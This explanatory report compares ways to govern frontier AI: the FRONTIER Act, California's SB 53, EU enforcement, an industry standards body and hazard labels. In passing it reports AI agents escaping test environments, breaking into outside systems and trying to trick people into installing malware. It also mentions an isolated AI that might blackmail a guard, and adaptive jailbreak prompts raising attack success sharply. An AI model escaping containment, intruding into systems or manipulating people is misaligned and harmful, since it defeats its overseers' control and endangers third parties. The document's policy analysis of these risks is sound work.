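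In the yearly audit, auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which could be poor, while licensed verifiers judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Verifiers can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and they examine models that the company uses only internally. They therefore have much of the power to inspect, though they work for private organisations that the developer hires. The Commerce Department can revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury.

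Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. Two competent verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

No verifier can block a release, and a developer may publish its report on the same day as the model. OpenAI's June blueprint would require evaluation before release but, as Khan points out, would not let the evaluator block the release either. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

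Suppose the secretary provisionally suspends a model on 1 March. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest unless the secretary replaces it with a final one, which lasts up to 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Anyone who violates an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful.

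The developer cannot challenge the provisional order in court until a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a court may never consider whether it was justified. This is a serious weakness, though the bill otherwise answers much of LawAI's complaint about due process. The secretary must publish final orders and send every order to Congress, and no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. These procedures partly make up for the lack of an independent regulator.

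Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than an independent regulator, would write most of the rules and license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department.

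Some of the most capable models may also fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. The bill requires the under secretary to consider these advances when reviewing the threshold, but allows only increases. Emergency orders would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An order covers modified copies of the model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights a week before the order and has no connection with the developer would probably be free to keep using them.

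In exchange for federal rules, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. According to the sponsors, these are the areas the bill itself regulates (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Co-sponsor Scott Peters praised the prospect of uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the bill as displacing the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If so, there would be a gap, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange an audit.

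A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department could order emergency action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill's sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment.

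After the same incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

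### California's first year

California already has a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. It passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. Its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

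SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or give anyone the power to stop a release. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation by a larger developer. Bad publicity may matter more than the fine to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why SB 53 is so modest. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may expose society to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

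In the year since SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. These incidents strengthen the case for requiring companies to report, but they don't show that the law has made any developer more careful. The law's means of checking on companies also need work. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the field of outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials must also decide which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and which incident reports to handle first.

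Expertise is also scarce. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the regulator and a company it regulates are recruiting from the same small group.

New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the three laws' lead sponsors called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software a "warning shot". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. Modest laws change little at careful companies, but they can force careless ones to catch up and can make voluntary promises enforceable.

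### The European Commission

The strongest powers now in force belong to the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

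The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

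Developers still do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The Commission is not an independent regulator in Sunstein's sense, because it is the EU's executive and proposes EU laws. But a US president cannot dismiss its officials, which may matter when the companies under investigation are American.

The first major test may come soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems.

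The Commission may not have the authority to act on those incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests, according to an October report in The Next Web. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a laboratory test counts as real-world testing when an agent unexpectedly breaks into a stranger's server. If the lawyers are right, Europe's powers begin too late to cover the kind of incident that prompted the investigations. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem because its emergency orders cover development and internal use.

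### International proposals

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories also want qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

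They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify that developers or states comply, and bring governments together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Capabilities are more closely tied to danger than a count of operations is, but they are harder to measure. The statement leaves open whether anyone could stop a release after a threshold is crossed. Verification would require countries to admit inspectors, which has long been a difficulty in arms control.

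The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so the signatories would mainly be regulating other countries' products. They do have some leverage, because a developer that refused testing could lose access to their markets, and the EU already has the legal power to bar a model from its market.

Separately, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes all six major powers that did not sign the September statement. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so countries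 would need to pass their own laws before anyone could use the compact to stop a release. Britain may be slow to pass one. A parliamentary committee asked for an AI bill in September, but according to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

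## An industry-funded standards body

A large part of a standards body's appeal is that companies could set one up without waiting for a new law, as long as enough of them are willing to join. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September and that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

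### The case for industry

Supporters begin by pointing out that most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which two former US government AI officials helped to write, agrees that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. An agency would have to recruit on government salaries and ask Congress for money to run large tests. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wants industry to provide most of the standards body's funding so that it can attract "world-class technical talent" and afford the computing power it needs.

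A private body could also change its tests faster than a US agency, which usually has to publish a draft rule and respond to public comments before the rule takes effect. That process often lasts more than a year. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first and replacing any that have become too easy.

The companies have a commercial reason to want a standing body too. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). If a standing body published its tests in advance, developers would have a better idea of what they had to pass.

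*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case for private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information. Companies would no longer be "grading their own homework", and the public would not have to rely entirely on governments' technical skill and speed.

Expertise is a good reason to let the companies' engineers help write the tests, but a weaker one for letting the companies decide what happens when a model fails one, because they also lose the most from a delay.

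### How FINRA works

The usual model for such a body is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It took its present form in 2007, but a predecessor began similar work in 1939.

FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, a federal law that requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Members pay fees based on factors such as their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. A firm that dislikes a decision can't stop paying and leave without giving up its business with the public. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, outnumber the industry's representatives on FINRA's board.

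The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects the organisation and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. If a firm refuses to give FINRA its trading records, for example, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private organisation probably can't use that much power without government review.

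FINRA has thousands of members and can lose almost any one of them with little effect. A similar body for frontier AI might have five or six, and losing one could deprive it of a large part of its budget and of the models it was meant to check.

### Hassabis's framework

The body that Hassabis proposed on 14 July 2026 would operate under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests that matter for national security.

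A model would count as frontier if it scored above thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. The FRONTIER Act and California's law instead set their thresholds by the number of operations used in training. Under Hassabis's rule, somebody has to run the benchmarks to find out whether a model is covered, and a company that wanted to avoid review would have reason to make its model score badly. He expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which might reduce that temptation.

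At first, companies would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release". Thirty days seems to be the maximum, so a company could comply by sharing a model one week before launch. Once the tests had proved effective, developers would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the US market. The standards body would then be a review board with the power to forbid a release. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective, or by what measure.

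The testers would examine what a model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They could also check AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would look for some good practices too, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and reasoning that people can read. The companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

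The rules could apply to any frontier model from any country, whether or not its weights are open. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. After a release, developers would work with the body to fix critical weaknesses. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Because the review comes shortly before release, it would do little about accidents during development, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment.

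### From a White House plan to a private authority

Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. An independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, and financial firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, would join AI companies in helping to set the standards. According to the report, as republished by Claims Journal, it was unclear which tests the regulator would require, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold shares to the public.

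The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's ideas, but at the end of August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order for the government's version had stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

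OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight.

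According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of that testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

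Membership was also undecided. The companies did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although those developers could come under the standards if their models became capable enough. Candidates for leadership positions included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. The working group had not yet approached all the candidates.

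Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already jointly founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes an industry-supported non-profit that works on biological and cyber dangers, the security of AI systems, and companies' safety frameworks. The new authority is supposed to be more directly involved in testing and enforcement than the Forum. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the authority would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another organisation.

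### Auditors by the end of the year

While the three companies were planning their authority, the White House made a separate agreement with a larger group. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give their internal safety staff enough authority, submit to outside assessment, and have a board committee review progress. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

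The original agreement had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published these deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026):

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
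| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping its promises |

Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their audits. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough.

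The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomed the agreement as a form of self-regulation but noted that questions remained. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm.

### Gadinis's case for independent standards

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues that a government regulator would be the wrong solution. Like Sunstein, he concludes that the Supreme Court has left almost no room for an agency independent of the president. He cites the Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Sunstein would still create a commission and try to protect it, but Gadinis would leave the standards to a private body, because the president could fire any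 federal official in charge of AI for displeasing him. Gadinis has the same objection to the Treasury's FINRA-style plan, which he says would now put the body under a Treasury official.

He argues that AI companies already have much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But nobody independent checks that companies follow their own procedures. He doesn't trust a company's legal structure to ensure that they do, because OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to be a check on its chief executive and collapsed when it tried to act as one. He wants a written standard and a group of auditors who verify that each company meets it.

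His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own organisations founded a committee in London to write international accounting standards. For about 25 years it was, in his words, a club. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. A new board took over in 2001. Its full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

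This history supports Gadinis's view that a private organisation can become independent of the industry that pays for it. But the club reformed because the SEC could withhold something the club wanted, and companies follow accounting standards largely because the law makes them publish audited accounts. No comparable law makes an AI company publish an audit against a common safety standard. The shared veto is the part of his model that would transfer best. If several governments had to approve the members of an AI standards board, the US president alone could not fill it with allies. Gadinis's plan also depends on how well auditors behave when the companies they check are paying them.

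### An authority without a supervisor

The plans differ most in what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | September agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every broker, by law | Frontier developers, by choice at first | Undecided beyond the three founders | Six companies, by choice |
| Who supervises it | SEC | Federal government | Nobody | Nobody |
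| Penalty for refusing | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release | Not set out | None announced |

The authority would copy FINRA's structure without the law that makes membership compulsory. A broker must obey FINRA or stop dealing with the public. But a developer whose model failed the authority's cyberattack test three weeks before a competitor's launch could leave the authority and release the model anyway, rather than fix it and lose customers. The companies most likely to leave would be the ones the authority most needed to restrain.

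In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools. She wants agreed ways to measure danger, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, a duty to fix problems found in testing, and a clear division of responsibilities.

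Most supporters of a standards body don't defend permanent self-regulation. Hassabis wants federal oversight from the start and legal force later, and OpenAI is also backing the FRONTIER Act. They see the voluntary stage as a chance to learn which tests work before a law makes them compulsory. Zuckerberg, who had opposed new rules, likewise called the September agreement "a start". Companies might face some pressure even without a law, for instance if large customers or insurers refused to deal with those the authority had not certified.

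This answer is reasonable if the second stage arrives. But the government's plan has already stalled once, and a working voluntary scheme would give politicians an excuse to put off a law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating voluntary rules as permanent could produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

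Governments could use the industry's expertise without leaving the decisions to it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft, which did not sign the September agreement, wants governments to build on the industry's standards but keep authority over the requirements.

### The antitrust problem

A standards body brings together companies that are supposed to compete. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as deals between rivals to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. Courts are more lenient towards shared technical standards and usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement on how to test for biological dangers would therefore probably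 be legal. An agreement to slow down development, which Hassabis's framework allows for, looks much more like a limit on output.

Good intentions may not protect a standards body from antitrust law. An American engineers' society banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

Government supervision can help protect an industry body from antitrust liability, as two cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the exchange liable for cutting off two outside brokers' connections to its members without a hearing, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected a challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them. An AI authority without a supervisor may therefore lack this protection as well as FINRA's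 power to compel.

The first lawsuit over cooperation between the companies came before the standards body existed. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claimed that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

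To find that executives made an agreement, courts normally want more evidence than similar public statements. The plaintiffs may point to the private talks about a standards body, which began before Amodei's appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But discussing testing standards is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. A standard could hurt a small developer even if membership stayed voluntary, because customers might demand a certificate that only large companies could afford.

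Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies share tests and incident reports. A coordinated slowdown would be legally safer if Congress authorised it or the government ordered it under a valid law, because it would not then depend on an agreement between competitors.

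## Hazard symbols and danger labels for AI

Labels are a more modest proposal than review boards, regulators or standards bodies. They don't require agreement on who may stop a release, and a sign on a door can warn someone who has never heard of the regulator.

### Yampolskiy's and Sandberg's signs

Yampolskiy's sign remained a suggestion. The picture caption in Live Science does not specify which systems would count as dangerous or where the "@" sign would go. A natural place would be the door of a room that holds an isolated system, to remind anyone entering of the laboratory's rules. One rule Yampolskiy suggested was to allow the AI only multiple-choice answers, because in conversation it might befriend or blackmail a guard.

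Anders Sandberg designed a much larger set in *Warning Signs for Tomorrow*, which appeared on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. Many of his signs are for technologies that hardly exist, such as stores of antimatter, but several fit AI. The sign for autonomous devices combines a square for the device, an eye for intelligence or awareness of its surroundings, and an arrow for action. It is for machines that may start acting at any time because they "want" to, since nobody can take their safety programming for granted. Another sign marks systems that might go through a "hard takeoff", in which they rapidly become smarter and more capable. Others mark self-replicating devices and systems that evolve freely. An AI agent that edits its successor's training program could qualify for three or four of these signs.

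*Warning* (2020), a post on a personal website, offers a similar sign for robots that look dormant but could move at any moment. Its author had found no existing symbol for that danger.

Sandberg also wanted to show the size of a threat. He had invented a scale for a role-playing game, and he extended it so that each step towards zero means ten times as many people in danger. Level 0 covers all of humanity, level 1 about a tenth, and level 2 a hundredth. As a formula:

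level = −log₁₀(people threatened ÷ all people)

With eight billion people alive, a threat to 80,000 of them is at level 5 and a threat to eight is at level 9. Level 10 is instead for dangers to other things people value, such as the biosphere or the economy.

A coloured border could show how likely the disaster is if someone ignores the sign. Black would mean certainty, red 10%, orange 1%, yellow 0.1%, and so on down to violet at one in a hundred million. With both marks, a sign would separately show the two parts of risk in the ISO/IEC definition, severity and probability.

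Sandberg himself worried that the colours might give people "a feeling of licence", since a 1% chance of trouble sounds acceptable. His worry was justified, especially for the largest threats. A level 0 sign with a yellow border means a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that threatens everyone. On average, that is eight million people, as many as in a level 3 disaster that is certain to happen. The colours may also confuse people, who often can't tell whether orange or yellow means more danger, according to *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of a hard takeoff, so any colour on that sign would be a guess.

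### Why a standard mark might help

A standard mark is most useful to people who haven't been told about the hazard. Suppose a laboratory keeps a self-improving agent on machines with no network connection. At night, after the researchers who know about it have gone home, a cleaner finds a loose network cable and plugs it into the server, which looks like any other. A sign over the socket would have cost a few dollars, and the cleaner could have heeded it without understanding AI or speaking the researchers' language. Sandberg makes a similar point about tiny machines, where he worries most about "invisible technology that might or might not be there".

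A mark also saves handlers from working out the danger themselves. A technician who sees the biohazard sign on a freezer can put on gloves and keep the door shut without knowing which virus is inside, because training covers the precautions. Laboratories could teach similar rules for an isolated AI, such as connecting nothing to it and asking someone before carrying out its requests. There is no agreed list of precautions for a chatbot on a phone, so a symbol alone might alarm users without helping them.

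Sandberg wants signs to be clear, easy to recognise and readable without colour vision. He points out that the existing symbols are rather arbitrary. People had to learn what the radiation trefoil means, and they would have to learn any AI symbol too before it could work across languages. Yampolskiy's choice of "@" may be harder to learn as a warning, since people see it every day in email addresses.

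### What the later schemes measure

Most later schemes give more detail than a symbol can. They measure different things, so a system that does well under one may not do well under another.

The Data Hazard Labels look most like Sandberg's signs. Natalie Zelenka and Nina Di Cara started Data Hazards in 2021, partly because many data projects that affect society technically have no research participants and so never go before an ethics committee. The first full version has eleven labels in the style of chemical warning signs. Some concern possible harm, such as "Danger of Misuse" and "Risk to Privacy", and others concern how researchers did the work, such as "Lacks Informed Consent". One label applies to anything that uses data, so by itself it can't distinguish one data project from another. *Data Hazard labels*, the project's own page, lists each hazard with precautions that should be in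 place before anyone deploys the research.

Researchers can choose the labels for their own projects, ideally with comments from other people. Román García, Welsh and colleagues (2025), in *Data Hazards as An Ethical Toolkit for Neuroscience*, accept that people will disagree about which labels apply and see this as a strength because it keeps the discussion going. That makes sense for a tool meant to get researchers thinking, but such disagreement would be a serious fault in a public warning, because two equally dangerous products could end up with different labels. *Data hazards in synthetic biology* adds that labels without safeguards could become "attention hazards", doing more harm than good by pointing people towards a danger.

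The Impact Assessment Card describes one use of an AI system, so a face-recognition model would need one card for unlocking phones and another for searching a crowd for suspects. Each card lists the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU AI Act, its benefits and risks, how the developer addresses those risks, and where to report problems. Bogucka and colleagues designed the card as a readable alternative to long impact assessment reports, so its accuracy depends on the assessment behind it. They mention two earlier labels, AI Nutrition Facts and the Open Ethics Label, which imitate food and energy labels. These two mostly disclose how a service works and what it does with data, rather than how dangerous it is.

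Hazard identifiers track particular faults. Security engineers already number publicly known software flaws, and *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same for AI, with identifiers such as ASH-2025-0023, where ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard". The identifiers would appear in a system card, a document about an AI product and its known limits.

In an example from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, users get dangerous medical advice out of a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the fault a number, strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a new version of the card that records the fix. A company with a long list of numbered faults may therefore have looked harder for them than one with an empty list, which may not have looked at all. The researchers would prefer a central body to assign the numbers.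 Until one exists, they would let companies do it, although they expect this to cause confusion and overlapping numbers.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, is the closest thing to a safety grade for an AI product. Testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out bad answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and defamation. A set of AI models then judges which answers break the rules, and people check a small sample. The grade depends on the share of bad answers (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). The top grade sets a fixed limit on that share. The other grades depend on the system's share divided by a reference share, which is the worse result of the two best small models with relatively open weights.

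| Grade | Rule | Share of bad answers if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Share of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 6% or more |

A chatbot with 0.8% bad answers would get "Very Good". If the small models then improve and the reference falls to 0.5%, the same chatbot will have 1.6 times as many bad answers as the reference, and its grade will drop to "Fair". Such grades help a buyer choose between products, but the buyer can't tell from them whether any of the products is safe enough.

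The benchmark used single prompts rather than long conversations and left out expert attackers. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, a tool that adapts its prompts to the model raised attackers' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade. The grade measures how a system behaves rather than what it can do, so a model that could design a pathogen but always refused would do very well.

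In February 2026, MLCommons announced plans for an AILuminate Risk Label that would summarise test results for decision-makers and non-specialists (MLCommons, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG back the programme. Google and Microsoft sell chatbots, so the label's independence can be questioned, as it can for an industry-funded standards body.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for biological laboratories. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the standards for each level as a set of technical and operational measures. "ASL-3" therefore referred to the strength of the safeguards, whereas Sandberg's levels refer to the size of the threat. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. It activated its ASL-3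 safeguards in May 2025.

Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the ASL-3 protections. But in its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic now asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, instead of assigning them to levels. This is a bad sign for graded danger labels, because Anthropic wrote the scale and had full access to its own models, yet still couldn't say with confidence which side of a line some of them were on.

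Other grades apply to whole companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades might help an investor or a job seeker, but customers can't use them to learn which of a company's models are dangerous.

### Chatbot warnings required by law

Twelve US states already require providers of companion chatbots to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Most of these laws cover chatbots that behave like people and keep up a relationship with the user over many conversations. Some states require the notice only at the start, while others require reminders during long conversations.

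By September 2026 the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The laws of Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues also give 2027 for Connecticut's law, but Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026.

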